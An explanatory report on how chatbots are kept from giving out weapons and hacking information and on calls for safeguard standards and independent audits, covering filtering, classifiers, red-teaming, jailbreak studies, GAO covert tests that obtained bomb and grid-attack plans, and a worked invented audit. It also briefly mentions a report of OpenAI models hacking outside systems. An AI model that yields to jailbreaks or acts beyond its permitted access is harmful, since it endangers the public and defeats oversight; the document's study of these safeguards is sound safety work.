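# Standards and independent audits for keeping dangerous information out of chatbot answers

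## How chatbots are kept from giving out dangerous information, and the call for outside checks

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini produces its answers with a large language model, a program that predicts which words should come next using patterns in an enormous body of text. Some of that text deals with explosives, poisons, dangerous viruses and ways into other people's computers. The companies behind the chatbots therefore add safeguards, which are any measures meant to keep a chatbot from giving dangerous help. They train the model to refuse, put filters around it and ban people who misuse it. Testers keep getting the information out anyway. In response, researchers, lawmakers and some of the companies have asked for a clearer statement of what safeguards must achieve and for checks by someone outside the company.

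### Why a language model holds dangerous knowledge

Developers train a model on text from websites, books and scientific papers, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit the text. The information in the text ends up spread across those weights, so an engineer cannot later find and delete a page on bomb-making. Developers clean the text before training, but Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Dark LLMs* that instructions for bomb-making, money laundering and hacking can still get through.

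Manuals are the easier part of the problem. Much of the rest is dual-use knowledge, which is valuable to legitimate science but dangerous in the wrong hands. A vaccine developer and someone who wants to start an epidemic would study much of the same virology. In such fields, hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal chains, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) explains, so a search for forbidden words cannot separate them. Newer models can also combine innocuous fragments into new harmful content, according to Lior Rokach, one of the four *Dark LLMs* researchers, in Ben-Gurion University's *Proceed with Caution*. If he is right, a model could still produce dangerous information after its developer had removed every manual.

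### The layers that hold it back

The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is to remove dangerous text from the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights (small by commercial standards), on filtered or unfiltered text. They first checked documents against a list of suspicious terms, and about 92% contained too few to need further review. In the full version of the method, a classifier (a small program that sorts text into categories) then scored the remaining documents and removed those it rated hazardous. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

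The team tested the filter by asking the models multiple-choice questions on harmless biology as a proxy for the dangerous kind, then tried to restore the missing knowledge through retraining. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. However, these models could still use the missing information when researchers supplied it in the conversation, as a web search might. This is a large gap in the protection because many chatbots now search the web.

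Filtering also risks removing good science. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information but still prefers it as the safer option because safeguards added later are not yet robust. A developer could train the missing material back in at reasonable cost, while an attacker would find that expensive. Commercial practice can lag well behind this research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, personal data and content unsafe for the workplace, but leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future versions.

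After the main training, developers teach the model to refuse by giving it examples of requests it should decline and rewarding it for declining them. Beam's developer trained one copy of the model for ability and another for safety, then used both to teach a single final model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk.

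Training a chatbot to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who compared such training to a "wrapper" over abilities that further training can quickly revive. Some researchers have tried unlearning, which alters the model's weights to erase a subject, but this may also damage related knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* instead proposes keeping the hazardous sentences in the training text and putting a marker in front of each.

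Filters on questions and answers sit outside the model. The AI company Anthropic built a well-known pair, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers listed the categories of content to permit and forbid, generated large numbers of artificial examples from that text, and trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's question, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it midway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Perez and Sharma (2026) reported a later version that judges an answer together with the conversation around it, since an answer can look harmless by itself. A classifier that needs little computing power screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. This used a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the conversation-reading classifier on every exchange, and the system refused about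 one in 2,000 exchanges in ordinary use.

The same researchers put the system through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker to find where safeguards fail. No attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. That is a good result, but an attacker who got five such answers would not have counted as successful. The company was also reporting on its own product, and advocates of outside checks want somebody else to examine claims of this kind.

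A company can monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across conversations, then restrict what an account can reach or close it. OpenAI lists account-level signals, differentiated access and enforcement among the protections for its GPT-5.6 models, and adds that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse," in a passage reprinted in the review *GPT-5.6*. A ban comes only after the suspicious activity, and a banned user may open another account or go to another company. A ban also raises the question of whom else the company should tell. In CIVICUS Lens' *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company’s policies* (2026), an interview with the AI governance researcher Caio Machado, the interviewers report that OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court over a ChatGPT user who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The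 plaintiffs, who include the provincial government, accuse the company of failing to warn the police about her.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls the whole arrangement "defense in depth". One layer may catch what another misses, but a working layer can also hide a broken one, as happened in autumn 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release, using several versions that OpenAI provided with different safeguards switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the outer biological filters rarely refused a set of requests that earlier models had refused without those filters. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every one. The versions with full safeguards had refused those requests all along, so a tester with only an ordinary account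 would probably not have noticed the problem.

Someone also has to decide what each layer treats as dangerous, and at present that is mostly the company. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that OpenAI was tightening ChatGPT's limits on information about weapons and past mass attacks, reducing the practical weapons information available to under-18s, and promising a public safety report for 2027. Outsiders had no vote on the change, though they may welcome it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a developer or a government can use data filtering, later training and controls on a running model to suppress a historical event or a political opinion just as effectively as a recipe for poison.

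### Jailbreaks, and why no system is immune

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to answer questions its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a dangerous field, so an attacker who has one does not need a new jailbreak for each question.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed the problem in December 2025. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) states that "no current generative AI systems are immune to such misuse". The main reason it gives is that these systems cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones, which attackers can disguise. It also cites a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, that nobody can fully secure any AI system. Researchers said they had broken one new system's safeguards a day after its release. Developers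 also have incentives to improve performance more than security. GAO did not recommend an audit regime, but it asked policymakers how benchmarks or auditing tools might help. The following year, its own staff ran covert tests and obtained viable attack plans from four chatbots in under 12 hours, according to Radar Digital's *GAO* (2026).

Chatbots are hard to secure partly because a language model has only a learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which unfamiliar wording can weaken. An ordinary access control follows a fixed rule, such as denying entry without a password. Justin St-Maurice, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said in Computerworld's *How ‘dark LLMs’ produce harmful outputs, despite guardrails* that language models "aren't secure systems in any deterministic sense". Developers also train the model to follow the user's instructions and to withhold harmful material.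 These goals can conflict, and jailbreaks exploit that conflict.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, found universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined by late 2025, but some systems were harder to break than others. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert attackers needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours and a new jailbreak of their own to get past the other's. Safeguards delay skilled attackers and keep out less skilled ones. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences, which an outsider could in principle check.

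### Where the call for outside checks came from

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, submitted to a US government agency in June 2023, included a section on open questions about independent assessments. The phrase that shaped the current debate came two years later, in press coverage of *Dark LLMs*.

Michael Fire, Yitzhak Elbazis, Adi Wasenstein and Lior Rokach, of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, released that paper in May 2025. They began with a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and found that many leading models were still vulnerable to it. They then developed it into a more comprehensive universal jailbreak, which got past the safeguards of nearly all the models they tried. The compromised models answered almost any question, often with step-by-step instructions for illegal acts. The "dark LLMs" of the title are models built without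 ethical limits or stripped of them, and criminals can buy some of them online.

The paper provides little data. Fire and colleagues do not name the models they tested, say how many there were, or give a success rate. They were responsible to withhold the prompts, but the missing counts make the result hard to compare with others. They wrote "nearly all" in the paper, but Fire told his university's magazine "every model we tested." The finding that a public jailbreak still worked after seven months is perhaps more telling, because it needs no new technique and concerns how companies respond to a known weakness.

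The researchers wrote to several leading providers, directly and through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. According to the paper, several did not reply and others answered that jailbreaks fell outside their programmes. Ben-Gurion University, however, says that only one major company failed to respond and that others dismissed the problem as non-critical. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that many vendors have no official channel for such reports, that those with one usually impose secrecy agreements, and that each vendor grades severity on its own opaque scale.

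The researchers made five recommendations:

- Developers should keep harmful content out of the training data.
- They should put "firewalls", meaning filters, between users and the model.
- They should develop machine unlearning, so that they can remove dangerous abilities from models already released.
- They should red-team continuously, publish the results and pay bounties for flaws.
- Governments, educators and civil society should treat unaligned models as a serious security risk, comparable to unlicensed weapons, and restrict casual access, above all for minors.

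The list does not include an outside audit, but the university's summary of the study mentions clear standards for independent oversight. In a later article, Ben-Gurion University's *Clear and Present Danger*, the researchers call for mandatory oversight and independent testing of the kind other high-risk industries undergo. By then, Rokach thought some companies had begun to look for weaknesses on their own initiative, though far from enough.

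Ihsen Alouani, who works on AI security at Queen's University Belfast, told The Guardian in May 2025 that companies should invest more in red-teaming and in making the models themselves robust. He also called for "clearer standards and independent oversight". Peter Garraghan of Lancaster University told the same newspaper that organisations should treat a language model like any other critical piece of software, with rigorous security testing and continuous red-teaming. A company could do everything Garraghan recommends with its own staff, but the independent oversight Alouani wants would have to come from outside.

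Later calls for outside checks draw on experience with social media. Luca Belli co-founded the machine-learning ethics team at Twitter (now X), where outside researchers could see internal data for as long as the company allowed it. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) concludes that access without a legal basis can end at any time. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* proposes bringing chatbots under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, which provides for a yearly independent audit.

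### Standard, evaluation, audit, licence

People in this debate often use these four words as if they meant roughly the same thing.

A standard is a written statement of what safeguards must achieve and how a company must demonstrate it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI proposed a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" assembled from defences each already used by at least one developer. Many companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks they test for and what they do about them. A framework can serve some of the same purposes as a standard, but the company writes it and can change it.

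An evaluation tests either what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Some capability evaluations measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the chatbot than with ordinary sources such as search engines and books. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests safeguards by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to break each model. Of the first four models, two withstood the attacks and two broke for under $300 each. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Results like these show how a model behaved in the test, but not whether the company investigates the accounts that its monitors flag.

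That would take an audit, in which an outsider checks a company's claims, records and practices against a standard or a law. An audit may include evaluations, but SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, though useful, was not an audit.

A licence is government permission that a company must have before it can do something. In 2023, OpenAI discussed independent assessments and the licensing of highly capable models under separate headings. People confuse the two because some proposals would license the auditors rather than the models. Such an auditor is usually called an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers. Someone can support licensing these auditors while opposing any licence for the models.

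There are four competing views on who should do the checking. Advocates of self-regulation would let the AI industry write its own standards and be responsible for meeting them. Others want the law to require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to undergo audits by private auditors. Supporters of government testing would assign the work to public bodies such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Opponents of audit mandates say compulsory audits would be expensive, prove little, and do nothing about open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

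## What a safeguard standard would require and what an auditor would check

A safeguard standard has to set out a claim specific enough for an auditor to check, such as that an untrained person with a month to spare could not get usable help from the chatbot with making a nerve agent. The claim that a chatbot is "safe" is too vague to audit. The standard must therefore define which information counts as dangerous, which attacker to plan for, how much resistance is enough, what evidence would show that the safeguards meet that level, and what the company must do when somebody finds a new jailbreak after release.

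### Which information, and in whose hands

Existing documents define dangerous information differently. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers sexual images of children and intimate images of real people who did not consent. FAR.AI's leaderboard leaves out the images and adds explosives.

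Even when a standard lists subjects, someone still has to judge each question. For FAR.AI's tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, had a language model draft 180 technical requests and outside experts review them. The researchers wanted requests that stay harmful however the user words them. A question about getting a gun to shoot into a crowd did not qualify, because the user can leave out the crowd and ask how to get a gun. Two experts rated each request. They mostly agreed about biology, nuclear and radiological material, and hacking, but agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures are used in teaching and industry.

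A standard that specified in full detail which questions a chatbot must refuse would itself be a list of dangerous questions. FAR.AI faced a similar problem with its successful jailbreaks, so it published a redacted report and offers the full one to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established researchers. A standards body could likewise publish the subjects and keep the test questions confidential.

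The usual measure of whether an answer matters is uplift, or how much it adds to what someone could get from ordinary sources. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues for making uplift a core metric of AI safety. NIST would have developers count existing AI models among those ordinary sources. This leaves a loophole, because once one company has released a model that provides the information, every other company can argue that its own model adds nothing.

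A standard would need to define the attacker as precisely as the dangerous information. NIST asks developers to write "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile names who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. For example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker as a "novice" with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

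That choice matters a great deal because safeguards that make a lone amateur give up may not stop a trained chemist or a well-funded group. A company that passes a test against the amateur has not shown that its safeguards would work against the others. Clymer and colleagues also concede that their method is hard to justify where a few answers would be enough to do serious harm.

### How much resistance is enough

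Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, a model passes if no known or easily found jailbreak from a defined family reliably gets usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. A jailbreak counts as reliable if it works on at least three quarters of the 72 test requests in one subject. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose.

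A fixed number has the advantage that a company cannot adjust it after seeing the results, but this one is lenient. A jailbreak that worked on 53 of the 72 requests would not count. The automatic graders also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people had identified in a sample, and a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and would not count. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and did not check whether the answers were accurate or gave any uplift. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges most of this and calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health", but it also suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI.

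Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at UK AISI, start from the harm instead. Their hypothetical developer sets a limit on the expected damage per year, and the safeguards are good enough if the chatbot adds less than that. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each person obtains in how many hours. Graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

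risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer works this out with and without the chatbot, and the difference is the uplift.

The calculation treats safeguards only as a delay. A novice who would make Q requests a day to an unprotected chatbot needs r/Q days to make r requests. Safeguards add E(r) days, the time needed to get around them for those r answers. The novice therefore needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success as in r/Q days without safeguards.

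This connects a red-team result to the danger people care about, which FAR.AI's percentage does not. But experts have to estimate how many people will try and how long they will persist, and nobody has good data on either. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they prefer it to having no model. That seems fair so long as the auditor reports how much the result changes when the estimates change.

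NIST tells developers to compare the remaining risk with their own risk tolerance, for which it gives no number. It also tells them to leave a "margin of safety", a buffer for what attackers may learn after release. The buffer should be larger where the harm is more severe or less certain.

### When a new jailbreak appears after release

A model that passes in March may fail in April because somebody posts a new jailbreak online. Clymer and colleagues would therefore keep the red team working for as long as the chatbot is on sale, and let it search the internet and buy jailbreaks as a real attacker might. If the estimated risk were on course to exceed the limit, the developer would have one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

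They admit that the month is arbitrary, but they tested it by simulating a sudden, complete collapse of the safeguards, with novices at various stages of their attempts. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because a novice still needs a long time to act on the answers. But a month is far too slow for an attack that takes days.

NIST sets no deadline. It asks companies to decide who is responsible for responding, to consider practice drills, to pay bounties for flaws, and to promise not to sue researchers who report them in good faith. The *Dark LLMs* researchers received replies that jailbreaks fell outside the bounty programme. Under a standard with these terms, an auditor would report those replies as a failing.

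A newer document from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that act outside their instructions. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term here for systems that already exist.) It is mostly not relevant to chatbot safeguards, because its definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed the system to take, such as answering a jailbreak prompt.

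### The documents and their status

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and on what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful answers, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and some keep the other two kinds working over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as red-teaming results and automated tests, and have outsiders either produce it or assess it.
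4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The institute also sees value in showing that written justification to outside reviewers and publishing a redacted version. The order of these steps is sound, and the example by Clymer and colleagues follows it. But the company writes the requirement in the first step and judges in the last whether it has met it, so it could set a weak requirement and easily pass.

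NIST's guidance is longer and more useful to an auditor. Its seven objectives range from identifying risks before training to publishing reports after release. For each practice, NIST lists the documents that would show whether a company followed it. For a red-team exercise, these record the goal, the team's expertise, the time and access it had, and how successful it was. NIST warns that following every practice cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model.

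The guidance is still unfinished. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, wrote it in January 2025 (the October 2026 document calls this body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). NIST's *Guidelines* page still listed it as a second public draft in March 2026. In November, NIST (2026) released a separate draft that defines terms for attacks on AI systems and the remedies for them, with comments open until 18 December. Common terms would help auditors compare results, but they would not set a minimum strength for a company's safeguards.

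*AILuminate Security*, by Goel, Parrish and colleagues, introduces version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The benchmark measures a model's "Resilience Gap", the difference between its safety score in ordinary use and its score under attack. MLCommons found that none of 39 models did as well under attack as in ordinary use.

This gap is useful to know but awkward to regulate, because a model that answers many harmful requests without a jailbreak cannot get much worse under attack. It could show a small gap and still be dangerous. The grades have a similar limitation because they compare each system with a reference system. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned "Excellent", and three earned "Very Good", which means somewhat better than the reference. MLCommons also withheld the systems' names, so customers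 cannot use the results to choose between them.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has gone furthest through the formal process. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a full European Standard, numbered EN 304 223, and national standards bodies reviewed and approved it, as the CADE Project explains. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's *ETSI EN 304 223*, the standard has 13 principles across five phases, from design to the end of a system's life. They deal with threats such as attackers corrupting the training data or hiding instructions in material the model reads. These are threats to the AI system itself, so a company could defend against them well and still sell a chatbot that explains how to make a poison.

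ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, deals even less directly with the content of answers. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. A certification body can audit a company against it, but the certificate covers the management system, not any chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks.

| Document | Status | Legally binding? | Pass mark for safeguards? |
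|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute principles | Published recommendations | No | No |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Second public draft | No | No |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark v0.5 | Draft release | No | No, only grades relative to a reference system |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published European Standard | No | No, covers cybersecurity |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published international standard | No | No, covers management |
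| FAR.AI Minimal Standard (Timm and colleagues) | Version 1.0 | No | Yes |

Standards like these usually gain legal force when a law or contract refers to them. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for the ETSI standard (EVS, 2025) lists no linked directive or regulation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to law, since companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The only document here with a pass mark comes from a research nonprofit, which has no power to require companies to meet it.

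### What an auditor would ask to see

The auditor would begin with the company's own claim. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria to find out what each one commits its company to do. These commitments matter more as lawmakers build the frameworks into reporting rules. An auditor can't check a statement that the company "may" run certain tests. The UK AI Security Institute suggests turning each rule for users into a requirement for safeguards, so that "users are not allowed to do this" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from doing this". The auditor can then compare the company's safeguards with current practice among frontier developers, which GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes.

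The auditor would next check the red-teaming records, including who did the testing and what they stood to gain, because total hours mean little without those details. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are hired for their skill at evading safeguards, are paid large sums for succeeding, and own no shares in the company. NIST adds that the team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could, and that the company should consider waiving its terms of service so that nobody holds back for fear of a lawsuit. The auditor would also confirm that the team attacked the version customers use, with the same safeguards in place.

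An auditor needs to know how often a filter misses dangerous requests and how often it blocks harmless ones, with both rates measured at the same settings, because a stricter filter misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more harmless ones. All of FAR.AI's test requests are harmful, so a chatbot that refused everything would pass. Anthropic's figure of one refusal in about 2,000 ordinary exchanges is reassuring for the average user, but most users never ask about viruses, so an auditor would want the rate for virologists and chemists. It would also be sensible to have people regrade a sample of answers, because FAR.AI's automatic graders missed many successful jailbreaks.

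Account bans need a separate test. If the company kept banning its red-teamers, they would spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues let them keep working, tell them when they would have been banned, and add a time penalty. A separate team measures how long a banned user would need to get past the identity checks and regain access. Experts then adjust that time to account for illegal methods a criminal might use, since testers can't try them.

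To check repairs, the auditor would ask for a log showing when each jailbreak was reported to the company, when staff confirmed it, when they fixed it, and who tested the fix. The test should include variations on the original jailbreak, because a patch for one wording can leave the underlying weakness in place. The log should also include reports that the company rejected. Otherwise, a public jailbreak that still works after seven months, like the one in *Dark LLMs*, might never appear in it.

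Companies often keep selling older models after releasing a new one, and an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. The newest model doesn't always have the strongest ones. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 had none of the 10 universal jailbreaks in biology that expert-chosen attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other subject. The auditor therefore needs a list of every version the company still offers, with separate results for each.

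The same goes for products that other firms build on the model. A tutoring app or a customer-service bot may run on a well-known company's model without that company's account checks or filters. NIST says such products may inherit the model's risks, and asks the original developer to tell the firms building them what precautions to take. An auditor would read the contracts and test a few products.

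### An invented audit

Suppose a company called Northmere sells a chatbot whose unprotected version could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Northmere claims that, with its safeguards, the model leads to fewer than 0.05 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years, by people with no biology training and less than $30,000. It also promises to fix any serious jailbreak within a month. The figures below are invented, and the 
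method is a simplified version of Clymer and colleagues' method.

Northmere's experts expect 10 serious attempts a year. Its red team found that evading safeguards and bans adds 8 weeks to the time an attacker needs to get the answers an unprotected chatbot would give in 4 weeks, and 12 weeks to the time needed to get 12 weeks' worth. An attacker who persists for 12 weeks therefore gets only as far as a user of an unprotected chatbot would in 4. The table shows each group's chance of success. The auditor added the last column.

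| How long the attacker persists | Share of attackers | No chatbot | Chatbot without safeguards | Northmere's own app | Partner's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 24 weeks | 10% | 1% | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.013 | 0.200 | 0.045 | 0.101 |
| Added by the chatbot | | | 0.187 | 0.032 | 0.088 |

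The claim holds on Northmere's evidence, since 0.032 is below 0.05. The auditor now tests that evidence. Two outside biologists agree that the red team's requests cover the steps a novice would need help with. Two of the 20 red-teamers own Northmere shares, so the auditor removes their results, which barely changes the estimate. People regrade a sample of the answers and find few errors. Northmere has withdrawn its older models. The repair log lists nine serious jailbreaks. Staff fixed eight within a month and the ninth after 47 days.

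The auditor then looks at who else sells the model. A homework-help firm offers it under its own name, with Northmere's filters but without identity checks or bans. An attacker using that service loses much less time, and the auditor's estimate of the added risk rises to 0.088 a year.

The auditor would report that the claim holds for Northmere's own app but fails for the model, because an attacker can use the homework product instead. Northmere also broke its repair promise once. Northmere should require its partner to add account checks, or stop supplying the model until the partner does, and then pay for a new test. The report would also need to warn that the app's pass depends on the guess of 10 attempts a year. With 20 attempts, the app would add 0.064 and fail too.

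### Passing on paper and failing with a user

GAO's covert tests show how a company could satisfy a checklist and still give a user an attack plan. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes prompts that GAO staff put to Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. Two of the chatbots produced information for building and setting off a bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. In every case the platform's safeguards refused, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO staff got past them using common techniques.

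An auditor who asked only whether each platform refuses dangerous requests and acts against suspicious accounts would have answered yes four times. GAO used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the plans were viable. A determined person might have pieced together a similar plan from maps and a search engine, so the viable plans do not establish uplift. They do show that measuring whether a safeguard works is different from measuring whether the outcome is safe.

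A standard can also miss failures outside the subjects it covers. Shooting at a substation falls into none of FAR.AI's five subjects, so a model could meet the Minimal Standard and still help to plan such an attack. The pass mark can let failures through too, because FAR.AI looks for a jailbreak that works on most requests in a subject, whereas GAO's staff needed only one plan from each chatbot. FAR.AI sent its requests through the interface that software developers use, while the public uses apps, whose filters and features may differ.

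An auditor could catch some of this by opening an ordinary account and posing as a malicious customer for a few days. The rest of the audit would still be necessary, because testing through an ordinary account would probably have missed the fault that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

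## The view that the industry should regulate itself

Northmere's own staff could have done most of the work in the hypothetical audit. They already had the red-team records, the repair log and the contract with the homework-help firm, and they could have added the missing account checks within days instead of waiting for an outside report. People who want the AI industry to regulate itself begin their case with this advantage. Few of them would exclude outsiders entirely, but they want the company to decide who examines what, and when, without any legal requirement.

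This is also the current policy of the US government. President Trump said in September 2026 that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance spoke the same day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

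### The case for leaving it to the companies

A developer knows things about its chatbot that outsiders cannot easily learn. Its staff can run the model with the safeguards switched off, read what people ask it, and consult the engineers who built the filters. An inspector who came for a few weeks would have to ask those staff what to inspect. Ziosi, Scott Singer and others accept in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise.

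The company is also the only one that can fix its model. When SecureBio told OpenAI that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had largely stopped refusing certain biological requests, OpenAI supplied a corrected version before release, without anyone having to prove that a rule had been broken or wait for a hearing. Supporters of self-regulation can fairly cite this as an example of their system working.

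Fixed rules quickly become outdated in a field that changes monthly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example from New York. An earlier version of the state's AI bill included a category for distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a stronger model. CSIS suspects that legislators were thinking of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model from January 2025. But the category would not have covered a developer who reached the same ability by another technique, and legislators removed it before the bill became law.

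Safeguards change just as quickly. Anthropic published its pair of classifiers in 2025 and a better design in 2026. A law requiring the 2025 design would have held companies to filters that Anthropic itself had since improved on. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A test written into law today might be obsolete within a year.

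Companies also have their own interest in making chatbots safe. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This is probably true of faults that customers notice. It is much less convincing for dangerous answers, because the victims of a poisoning would mostly not be the chatbot's paying customers, and an ordinary customer never finds out how the chatbot would have answered the poisoner.

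Some people hold a similar view because they distrust government regulation. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and do not need a regulator that the White House controls. He only partly supports self-regulation, though, since he wants independent bodies to set the standards and do the auditing.

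The argument from knowledge shows that the company must take part in the check, but not that it should judge the result. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside the company knew of the risk, but their knowledge didn't prevent the hacking.

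### Published frameworks, and the laws that rest on them

The simplest form of self-regulation is for a company to publish what it will do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks, twelve companies had published one, and six others had promised to but had not. CSIS interprets the industry's preference for loose frameworks as a wish to keep decisions in-house, which does not necessarily mean that companies want to do less.

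California and New York have since made publication compulsory for the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. Developers must publish a framework, assess their models for catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident and lacks California's whistleblower protections. The main duties in both states apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations.

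Neither law sets a minimum standard for safeguards or requires anyone outside the company to check them. Legislators in both states tried to require audits. SB 53's drafters added an audit requirement in July 2025 but removed it before the bill reached Newsom. The first version of RAISE included one, but it met fierce opposition, according to CSIS, and the text Hochul signed left it out. A developer now has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator, but it doesn't have to use one.

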